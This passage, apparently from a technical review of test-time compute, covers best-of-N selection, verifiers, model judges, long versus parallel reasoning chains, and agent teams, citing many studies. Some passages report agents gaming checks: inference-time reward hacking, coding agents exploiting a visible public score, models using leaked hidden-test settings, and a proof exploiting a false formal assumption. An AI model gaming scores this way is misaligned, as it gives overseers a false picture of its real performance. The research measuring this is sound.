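Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that returns a random attempt from among those that pass. Suppose every correct program passes and a wrong one passes with probability f. The share of attempts that pass is then s = p + f(1 − p), and

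accuracy = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Accuracy is the share of passing programs that are correct, multiplied by the chance that at least one program passes. Increasing N raises the second factor toward 100% but doesn't affect the first, which is therefore a ceiling on accuracy. If 5% of wrong programs pass (f = 5%), the ceiling is 95% for a problem the model solves half the time, 69% at p = 10% and 17% at p = 1%. It is lowest on hard problems, where a large N should have helped most. At p = 1%, 299 attempts give 95% coverage but 17% accuracy.

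The same thing happens with checks on mathematical solutions. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts review solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions accepted after two attempts, 35% of those accepted after three or four, and 49% of those accepted after five to eight. Language models that reviewed the same solutions found less than half as many errors as the experts, or slightly more than half at best.

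A weak test suite may also prevent many copies of a weak model from matching a strong one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs using the short test suites of two programming benchmarks, then checked the selected programs with much longer hidden suites. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short suite but failed the long one. As a result, some of them could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also counted a penalty for delivering a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free.

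### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. For the statement it is given, f is zero, so accuracy equals coverage and more attempts never lower accuracy. However, someone has to write the problem in the formal language, and the attempts have to be formal proofs.

The remaining weak point is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an olympiad problem about an infinite word with a smallest repeating period. The formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but mistakenly included zero among those numbers. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero is always a period and the assumption was false. Anything follows from a false assumption, and a model used this to prove the statement. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the proof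 did not address the original problem.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check for theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The developers added this check after a model reviewer approved a statement about Fresnel integrals whose assumptions could not all hold. Model reviewers also miss other errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistics, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review until a human looking for counterexamples found them. Still, a person has to check a statement only once, however many instances then try to prove it, whereas the work of checking attempts one by one would grow with every instance.

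### Trained scoring models

Where no tests or formal proofs exist, developers can train a model to score the attempts in best-of-N. This requires many examples of good and bad attempts at similar tasks, and the result depends heavily on the quality of the scorer. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent fixed 55.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one run per bug. Selecting among eight runs per bug with a scorer that writes a predicted test report before judging raised this to 68.2%. Two other trained scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6%, and one of them stopped improving at around five runs.

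When a scorer makes mistakes, the attempt that best-of-N selects may be very good, or it may be one that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer and gets the top score. By the coverage formula, the chance that the system returns an exploit is 1% with ten attempts, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Selecting by score is enough to find the exploit, even if nobody intended it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term inference-time reward hacking for cases where, past some threshold, true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

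*The Little Scientist* (2026) tested selection among programs that find patterns in DNA. The researchers drew many candidate programs, chose the one that scored highest on a small test of 15 synthetic examples, and then measured it on the full benchmark. In one pool, the program with the highest score on the small test was badly flawed. As the researchers drew more candidates, they increasingly chose that program, and the benchmark score fell. In a second pool without such a program, the benchmark score rose and then levelled off.

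How often this happens depends on the scorer's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a scorer that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested faulty scorers on robot control, where the system generates N possible actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. In one group of human-safety tasks, which was chosen because it showed the effect strongly, the share completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Over all 60 cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. The faulty scorers therefore lost about half of the possible gain, which is more typical than an outright reversal.

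Attempts are also more likely to exploit a check when the agent can see its own score. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), 13 coding agents could see a public score while they worked, and a hidden score measured real performance. Of 1,326 runs, 403 exploited the public score, and the more capable agents did so more often. A system that kept the run with the highest public score would favour the runs that exploited it. Hidden tests can also be exploited if the task description reveals their settings. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three of twelve task descriptions did this, and at least one model used each leak.

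### A model as judge

The most flexible selector is a general language model that reads the attempts and picks one. It needs no training data or tests, so it works on almost any task, but each judgement uses tokens, sometimes as many as another attempt. Because the judge reads the reasoning as well as the answer, it can recognise a correct answer that a majority vote would reject. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which judges that read complete solutions chose the correct answer on seven more puzzles than a majority vote over the same attempts. In all seven, the correct answer was in the minority.

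Judges make both random and systematic errors, and repeating the judgement removes only the random ones. Suppose a judge comparing a correct attempt with a wrong one prefers the wrong one in 40% of calls. The majority of 101 calls is then wrong only about 2% of the time. If the judge prefers the wrong one in 60% of calls, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

Buvanesh and colleagues measured both kinds of error in two open models, each of which judged its own 128 attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles. Random error kept shrinking as the models did more judging, while systematic error fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that systematic error accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error that remains after extensive judging. Their method splits the attempts into random groups of four, scores each group together, then reshuffles and repeats, averaging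 the scores. On mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the best earlier method, and on programming it was about equal. Accuracy still levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

Different judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote of the judges lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct on that benchmark, but not on a set of hard science questions. Judges also tend to favour an attempt because of its position in the prompt, but this bias is easier to correct. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a preference only if it is the same both times.

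Long agent runs are harder to judge than short answers. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges did worse at picking one sound run from among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed one, and the drop was largest when they had to follow the whole process. On one benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), single runs succeeded 76.1% of the time and coverage (the share of tasks that at least one run solved) was 84.4%. An elaborate tournament with repeated scoring reached 78.2%, about a quarter of the available gain.

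### Writing a new answer from all the attempts

A model can read all the attempts and write a new answer instead of choosing one of them. Coverage then no longer limits accuracy, because the new answer can be correct even when every attempt is wrong. When that happens, the model may have solved the problem again from scratch rather than combined the good parts of the failed attempts.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by giving the same model a fresh attempt without showing it the earlier ones. The 4-billion-parameter model attempted 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. The table shows accuracy for sets of four attempts.

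| Correct attempts among the four | New answer after reading them | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four attempts were wrong, reading them lowered the model's accuracy. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered it, so the wrong answers may not be the whole cause. Reading the attempts seemed most useful when exactly one was correct, but that difference was not statistically significant. When two or more were correct, a vote did at least as well and took no extra compute. The experiment used a small model without special training, so it is a weak test of the method. Farmanfarmaian cites two systems from 2025 that were trained to combine attempts and did better than selection.

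Studies of agents have reached conflicting results on whether to pick one attempt or combine several. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that writing a new answer beat picking one run by a wide margin on long research reports, where different runs find different useful material. The two methods were closer on search tasks, where a run is usually either right or wrong. In the pipelines tested in *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge that picked one output did much better than a model that blended all of them, because blending turned the best output into a compromise. Blending probably helps when the attempts contain separate facts that can be combined, and lowers quality when the best attempt depends on one consistent line of argument.

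### Five low-cost models and one expensive one

Most of these studies examine one selection method in one domain. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared several methods on the same attempts and counted the dollar cost of every model call, including the judge's. They fixed the set of 350 tasks before the evaluation began: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows across simulated apps and 30 in a computer terminal. The low-cost models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. For comparison, they also ran Claude Opus 5.5 once on each task.

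On the mathematics and programming tasks, each low-cost model answered once, made two attempts with a simple rule for choosing between them, or made three attempts that the same model then judged. The simple rule was a vote in mathematics and, in programming, the number of public examples passed (the sample inputs and outputs printed with the task). Two of the models also critiqued and revised a single answer, which changed their scores by about a point or less on average.

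In programming, across the five models, two attempts with public examples solved 31 tasks that a single attempt had failed, and failed none that it had solved. Three attempts with a judge did worse than a single attempt, mainly because the judging step often ended without a usable choice and the system submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues then compared other selection rules on the same three saved programs for each task.

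| Selection from the same programs | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if the judge fails | 437 |
| Public examples | 453 |
| Coverage (at least one correct program) | 457 |

A single attempt at each task solved 419 tasks. Keeping a program when the judge failed recovered 61 tasks at no extra cost, and this fallback moved the result from 8.6 points below a single attempt to 3.6 points above it. Selecting with public examples reached a conversion of 99% and, because it needed no judge, cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. On the 98 tasks with both correct and incorrect programs, public examples found a correct one 94 times, the judge with the fallback 78 times and the judge alone 61 times. Using the judge only to break ties between programs solved 452 tasks, one fewer than using the examples alone. Programming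 contests supply such examples with every task, but ordinary software work often doesn't.

In mathematics, the judge with the same fallback answered 186 of 292 problems correctly and a vote answered 182, while at least one of the three attempts was correct on 209. The difference of four is well within chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Both methods chose a correct answer on close to nine-tenths of those 209 problems, so most of their failures were on problems that none of the three attempts had solved.

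Test-time compute compares less favourably in dollar terms on cheap models. The table lists the most accurate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash setting in each domain (the cheaper one if two tied) and its average cost per task.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60, $0.103 | 52 of 60, $0.176 (three attempts and a judge) |
| Programming | 93 of 100, $0.028 | 99 of 100, $0.013 (one attempt) |
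| App workflows | 148 of 160, $0.097 | 82 of 160, $0.020 (two plans) |
| Terminal | 13 of 30, $1.93 | 3 of 30, $0.307 (one attempt) |

In mathematics, extra attempts raised Flash from 46 correct answers to 52, but a single Opus attempt was cheaper and more accurate. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that price, the judged version costs $0.088 per task, and a vote among three attempts, which gets 50 right, costs $0.072. Both are then cheaper than a single Opus attempt but less accurate. In programming, six of the seven Opus failures came from a software library missing from the test environment. With the library installed, Opus scored 99, and a single Flash attempt matched that score for less money. The study covers at most three attempts per task, so it does not show how a cheap model would perform with a hundred.

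### Actions that cannot be undone

Best-of-N works only if the system can discard the attempts it does not choose. It can discard a proof or an edit to a copy of a code repository, but not a sent email or a paid bill. Ten agents working independently in one real inbox would send ten emails, and choosing the best run afterwards would not recall the other nine.

For the app workflows, Yang and colleagues therefore had each model write two or four plans, pick one and carry out only that plan. They did not let a system reset the environment or choose among finished runs. Nobody can measure coverage this way, because the rejected plans never run. The selector also has less information, since it has to predict which plan will work without seeing any results.

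Comparing plans brought small gains at best. Flash completed 78 of 160 workflows without it, 82 with two plans and 81 with four. Averaged over the five models, success fell by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. Much of that decline came from models that failed before acting. With two plans, GPT-OSS-120B failed to produce a usable plan or choice on 117 workflows, and MiniMax M2.5 failed on 159. Their results therefore show how fragile the procedure was, but give little evidence about whether comparing plans is worthwhile. Reviewing progress after every two steps, which needs no second attempt, reduced the number of workflows Flash completed from 78 to 55.

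## One long chain of thought or many shorter ones

A model can use 80,000 tokens for one long chain of thought or for eight chains of 10,000 each. The long chain has the advantage if the model can use its early work to correct and extend itself. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If it never notices its errors, it solves the problem once in 1,024 tries, so independent attempts need about 10,000 steps in total on average. If it notices each error at once and tries the step again, it needs only 20 steps on average. But if it makes the same error on every retry, the extra length is wasted and only a fresh attempt can help.

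Results differ across the published comparisons mostly because the tested models varied in how well they noticed and corrected their own errors. Many of the 2025 experiments also made models write far more than they had learned to write in training, which is a poor test of long reasoning.

### Forcing a model to continue

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, the usual way to lengthen a chain of thought without training. The software blocks the marker that ends the model's thinking and optionally adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the marker early.

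*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied this to three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On GSM-8K, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) normally thought for 385 tokens and got 82.2% of the problems right. Forcing it to think longer raised its accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then lowered it to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM-8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The researchers call the decline overthinking.

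They then split 16,000 tokens among separate attempts and took a majority vote, which scored about 92%, 10.1 points above a single normal attempt. Voting therefore accounts for only 10 points of the 22-point gap between the two methods. The other 12 are accuracy the model lost when it was forced past its normal stopping point. GSM-8K also suits voting, because at 385 tokens per attempt the budget covers about 40 attempts.

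Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by how scattered the model's answers are. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve whose centre lies at a distance d from the best answer, and the reward falls off around the best answer in a second bell curve. If S is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

S^(−1/2) · e^(−d²/(2S))

which is highest at S = d². A model whose answers cluster in the wrong place therefore gains from a little added randomness and loses from a lot. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the final answers, a measure of their scatter, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM-8K as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. So answers did scatter as accuracy fell. That doesn't show that scatter also caused the early gain, which could just as well come from the model catching a few mistakes.

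### Why the longer chains are more often wrong

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled five answers to each question from QwQ, LIMO (another open reasoning model) and several sizes of R1. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. When a model answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, its correct solutions were shorter on average, for every model and every test. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern. On mathematics benchmarks, picking the shortest chain instead of a random one raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model and test.

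Cutting a chain short would not necessarily improve it. A chain that goes wrong early tends to run on while the model looks for a way out, so length may be a result of the error rather than its cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy on several AIME problems rose with the length of its thoughts, peaked and then fell. Length is also a weak basis for choosing an answer. Zeng and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter R1 model make 16 attempts at each AIME problem. Taking the shortest solution gave 62.0% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for a majority vote and 73.8% for a vote that gave extra weight to short solutions.

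In a second experiment, which gets closer to the cause, Zeng and colleagues prompted the models to continue past their answers up to 40 times on 90 AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest R1 model got steadily worse, while the others improved at first and then fluctuated. In every model, fewer than 10% of the answers went from wrong to right. When an answer was wrong, the models usually kept it. This happened in 72% of revisions by the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, 54% of LIMO's and 32% of QwQ's. QwQ and the smallest R1 model also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

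At equal token counts, separate attempts by QwQ and the larger R1 model reached a correct answer on more AIME problems than repeated revision did. Revision was more accurate than voting among separate attempts only at small budgets. It helped the R1 model up to about 10,000 tokens, whereas a vote needs at least three attempts before it can change the answer.

### A saturation formula and its weak assumption

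Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, propose one formula for both methods, the coverage formula multiplied by a ceiling, F_max:

F(N) = F_max · (1 − (1 − p)^N)

N counts either separate attempts or rounds in which the model rethinks its previous answer, p is the chance that one of them succeeds, and F_max is the best the model could do with an unlimited budget. Going from N to N + 1 adds F_max · p · (1 − p)^N, so a user who wants at least a gain of ε from the next attempt should stop at

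N* = ln(ε / (F_max · p)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With F_max = 80%, p = 30% and ε = one point, N* is 9.

Separate attempts at a problem meet the independence assumption, although p varies across the problems in a benchmark. For rethinking, the formula holds only if every round has the same chance of fixing a wrong answer and right answers stay right. Wang and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, but it does not hold in their data. The table shows coverage, in percent, for the R1 model with 7 billion parameters.

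| Attempts or rounds | AIME 2024, rethinking | AIME 2024, separate | AIME 2025, rethinking | AIME 2025, separate | GPQA, rethinking | GPQA, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 75.8 |
| 8 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 85.5 |
| 32 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 90.4 |

On both AIME tests, rethinking gained nothing between round 8 and round 32, while separate attempts solved two or three more of the 30 problems. A lower F_max for rethinking would fit these curves, but F_max is supposed to depend only on the model and the task, and the separate attempts show that the model can solve more. The dependence of later rounds on earlier ones is clearer on GPQA. Each question has only a few options, so guessing afresh each time would soon hit the right one, which is why separate attempts reached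 90% coverage. Rethinking reached 59% because the model kept returning to the options it had already chosen.

The model also abandoned some of the right answers it found. After eight rounds on AIME 2025, coverage was 60% but the latest answer was right on 40% of the problems, so this happened on at least six of the 30.

Wang and colleagues report that the formula predicts where individual MATH-500 problems stop improving, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.80 for separate attempts. But they estimate each problem's p from its own 32 attempts, so the predictions and outcomes draw on much the same data. For the rethinking results, the appendix also sets p to k/32 when a problem is first solved in round k, whereas the standard estimate is 1/k. Taken literally, this gives a problem solved in the first round a 3% chance per round and one solved in the last round a 100% chance, when the problem solved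 earlier should have the higher chance.

### Problems that need serial depth

Separate attempts look better so far, but all of these experiments used short problems or models that revise badly. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) construct problems for which many short chains cannot replace a long one. The model gets a shuffled list of the links in a network, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must find which destination the starting point connects to.

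Mirtaheri and colleagues treat a chain of thought as a series of lookups in a network, each of which reveals the neighbours of one point. In the simplest case, the network consists of two separate lines of L links each. A chain with L − 1 lookups can follow a line to its end and always answers correctly. They prove that a chain with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time, so voting over many such chains does not improve accuracy.

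In a harder family of networks, the route passes a series of junctions, each with a short branch and a long one that look alike from there. A chain with a tight length limit reaches the end only if it happens to pick enough short branches. The table shows this for an invented route with 20 junctions, where the short branch takes one step and the long one takes two.

| Steps allowed per chain | Chance that one chain arrives | Chains needed for a 95% chance | Total steps allowed |
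|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 1 | 40 |
| 30 | 59% | 4 | 120 |
| 25 | 2.1% | 144 | 3,600 |
| 22 | 0.02% | 14,886 | about 327,000 |

Cutting the chain from 40 steps to 22 multiplies the total work by about 8,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove more generally that if the limit on chain length is a fixed fraction below the average route length, the number of chains needed for a vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. They also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any such connection problem with one sufficiently long chain, while a vote over chains of constant length performs close to chance.

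The proofs about junctions make the simplifying assumption that tokens act as lookups, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained small models from scratch on networks with up to five levels of junctions. Models that learned to write out a whole search, including dead ends, solved every problem. On the hardest networks, models that learned to write only the direct path gave a valid path 11% of the time, and models that learned to write only the shortest path never did. Three open models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, needed about a thousand tokens on a similar puzzle before they did better than guessing, and voting among shorter chains barely helped. Beyond that length, adding more tokens helped less, and running more attempts became more efficient.

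The puzzles are artificial and designed to favour long chains. But ordinary reasoning has the same structure whenever one result is needed to find the next, as in a long derivation or a hard debugging session.

### Why separate attempts stall, and why revision often does too

Gains from separate attempts stall even on problems without this structure, because each attempt has a small chance p of solving the problems that remain, and running more attempts doesn't raise p. Building on an earlier attempt might raise it. Rance and colleagues make this the main argument for sequential methods, but show that existing ones seldom deliver the benefit.

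Researchers tested three ways of revising answers with three models on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games, 27 combinations in all. In 53.8% of the runs, the system got stuck within its first four steps on one group of answers, which they call an attractor. This is a problem only if the answers are wrong, so they compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both settled. In 15.4% of the pairs, one run had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. At least 7.7% of the attractors were therefore wrong even though the model could have done better, and escaping them would raise accuracy by about 5.8 points.

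With GPT-OSS-120B alone, the strongest of the three models, revision did not consistently cover more problems than the same number of separate attempts. With weaker models mixed in, revision covered more problems but also abandoned correct answers more often. A schedule that used the mix of models to explore and the strong model to preserve correct answers gained just over two points. There are thus good reasons in principle to prefer revision, but for a single model without extra training, the two approaches perform about equally.

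### Models trained to think longer

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) explicitly distinguishes forcing a model to continue from training it to think for longer. A model given "Wait" after a sound solution has to keep writing, and its training may never have rewarded using the extra space well. OpenAI's o1 and other models trained by reinforcement learning write long chains because long chains earned more reward. The experiments with forced thinking show that small R1 models do badly outside their normal range of lengths, but they provide little evidence about how much a current model gains from the length it learned to use.

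Mirtaheri and colleagues saw this on a small scale. They retrained one of their direct-path models on its own verified solutions for four rounds. Its rate of valid solutions rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer.

The most informative equal-budget comparison uses a model trained for both methods. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, with reinforcement learning and tested it on 456 hard programming contest problems. Training rewarded correct programs at every stage and accurate judgements, so the model had practised judging and revising its own work, which QwQ and the R1 models did poorly. In the sequential version, the model writes a program, judges it eight times, and revises it in light of one of the negative judgements, stopping when all eight are positive. In the parallel version,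 it writes several programs separately and submits the one with the most positive judgements.

| Arrangement | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with more revision | about 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads, each with up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision beat separate attempts at every budget and levelled off at 55%. Running 16 revising threads added six points but used about 15 times as many tokens. Separate attempts did worse partly because the model didn't always select a correct program when it had written one. In a side test with eight attempts per problem, at least one program was correct on 54% of the problems, but the model, using its own judgement, picked a correct one on only 48%.

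Training also improved accuracy within a single chain, which rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of chain length as the chains grew longer during reinforcement learning. Training time limits how far this method can go in practice, because at an average of 100,000 tokens per chain one training step took about four hours on 256 GPUs. At 256 attempts, the trained model also had higher coverage than its starting point (73% against 57–59%), unlike the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied.

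*The Sequential Edge* (2025) likewise reports that chains run in sequence beat a parallel vote at matched compute, in tests on the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the gain comes from its weighted vote, which counts chains more heavily when they have lower entropy, meaning that the model was more certain of its text. On GPQA, the same six chains from GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.2% with the weighted vote and 70.2% with a plain majority vote.

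### Equal tokens, unequal time and energy

In a standard transformer, one long chain of thought takes more computation than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its chain. Attention computation therefore grows with the square of the chain's length, so one chain of 80,000 tokens needs about eight times as much of it as eight chains of 10,000.

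Parallel attempts can also share hardware, because at each step a chip reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, estimate that on large Nvidia chips, memory speed remains the bottleneck up to a batch of about 150 to 300 attempts, depending on the chip. On one set of programming tasks, they found that eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.73 times as long as one. A single long chain doesn't benefit from this sharing, and neither do additional attempts on a busy server whose batches other users already fill.

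The experiment compared eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with public tests to choose among them, against one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. Both models write programs without long reasoning, so this was not a comparison of long chains with short ones.

| Benchmark | Small model, eight attempts | Large model, one attempt | Speed-up | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
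| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The last two columns compare the small model with the large one. Retries worked best where the small model could solve nearly the same problems as the large model, but less reliably. On BigCodeBench, its coverage was only 1.4 points lower than the large model's after 50 attempts each. On LiveCodeBench, the gap was 5.7 points, and more sampling did not close it. An even smaller 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench to match a single attempt by a 14-billion-parameter model. On two Apple laptop chips, those 16 attempts took more time and energy than the single attempt.

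### Conditions that favour each method

Splitting a token budget across several chains makes sense only if each chain is long enough for a complete attempt. On AIME, the models that Zeng and colleagues tested lost considerable accuracy when the limit per answer fell below 16,000 tokens, so a budget of 16,000 is better used on one chain than on eight chains of 2,000. On GSM-8K, the same budget is enough for dozens of complete attempts.

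Above that minimum, a longer chain is better if each step depends on the result of the one before and the model can detect its errors, either through training or by running a test. Separate attempts are better if there are several unrelated routes to a solution and an easy way to recognise success, or if the model tends to stick with its first answer. The type of problem alone doesn't determine which approach is better. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two on two puzzles with the same amount of compute. Searching within one chain did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They attribute such losses partly to training on fixed examples of search, which can lock a model into a poor strategy.

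The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that, for a model that revises well, it is sensible to add rounds of revision until accuracy levels off before adding threads. A user who can't wait for 16 rounds may still prefer separate attempts, even though they are a few points less accurate.

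## Teams of agents that share their findings

Agents in a team work at the same time and read one another's findings while the search is still going on. This is meant to combine the speed of separate parallel attempts, which cannot build on one another, with the advantage of revision within one chain, which builds on earlier work but has to wait for it.

A hypothetical task shows how much sharing solutions can help. It has six stages in a row, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each one. A single agent finishes 1.6% of the time, and at least one of five separate agents finishes 7.6% of the time. If the five share every solution, the team gets through a stage whenever any member does, which happens 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5), so it finishes all six stages 83% of the time. The team does better because no single agent has to get through every stage itself. The calculation assumes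 that agents recognise a correct solution and that sharing has no overhead.

### What sharing adds and what it costs

The games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 resemble this example. Each has six to ten levels and no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 25 of them. They chose this model because newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, do well on the benchmark and so have less room to improve. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, about as many as the best of 13 separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, about as many as the best of 33. Separate agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens to match the teams of three and 4.9 times as many to match the teams of five.

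Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. On one of these four, all 64 separate attempts failed, so the chance of success per attempt is probably below 4.6%, and five separate attempts would include a success at most 21% of the time. Teams of five solved it in 65% of their 20 runs, which is more than extra attempts can explain.

Sharing also reduces repeated work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the average number of turns per agent on hard web-research questions fell from 304 for a lone agent to 205 in a group of eight. The group therefore took 5.4 times as many turns as one agent, rather than eight times as many. Because each agent has its own context, a team can also take in more material than any one member. The share of correct answers that relied on a document only a teammate had opened rose from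 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

The most obvious drawback of sharing is the amount of reading. If ten agents each write a 500-token note per round and read everyone else's, each reads 4,500 tokens and the team reads 45,000. With 100 agents, each reads 49,500 and the team nearly 5 million, so ten times the agents do 110 times the reading. When Qi and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which every agent reads every other agent's work, going from two agents to sixteen raised the tokens per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

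An agent that reads short notes on three hours of work also misses the details that their author thought unimportant. Finally, agents that read the same notes tend to pursue the same idea, which reduces the variety that makes extra attempts useful.

### Ten teams of ten

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of agents. They used 12 long tasks with automatic scorers, ranging from writing fast programs for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. Each agent, a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task. The teams had no hierarchy and shared a forum, where the software labeled each note with its author's best score so far. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 separate agents and 10 or 11 teams of ten. Higher scores in the table are better.

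| Task | One agent, average | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity measurements (Dabic) | 9.5 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Source of groundwater pollution (Borden) | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Carleson formalisation | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
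| Balancing load between chips | 0.566 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Choosing data to label | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser exploit | 3.75 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| Chip program: KDA Chunk Forward | 7.27 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Chip program: Kimi-Linear Decode | 0.724 | 1.334 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Chip program: SwinMLP | 3.58 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Design of a stiff beam | 7.81 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

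The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. On four tasks, even the average team beat the best of 100 agents. The largest gain was on the Carleson task, where agents fill gaps in a formal proof of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The score is the percentage of gaps filled. Completed proofs stay in the project and a proof checker confirms each one, so this task resembles the staged example above.

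The teams scored 27% higher on average across all 12 tasks, but only 12% higher without the Carleson task. The last column is also noisy because only 10 or 11 teams ran, so the best of ten is nearly the single highest score. The comparison at 50 agents is more reliable. Five teams beat 50 separate agents on 11 of the 12 tasks, scoring 45.8 against 17.7 on the Carleson task.

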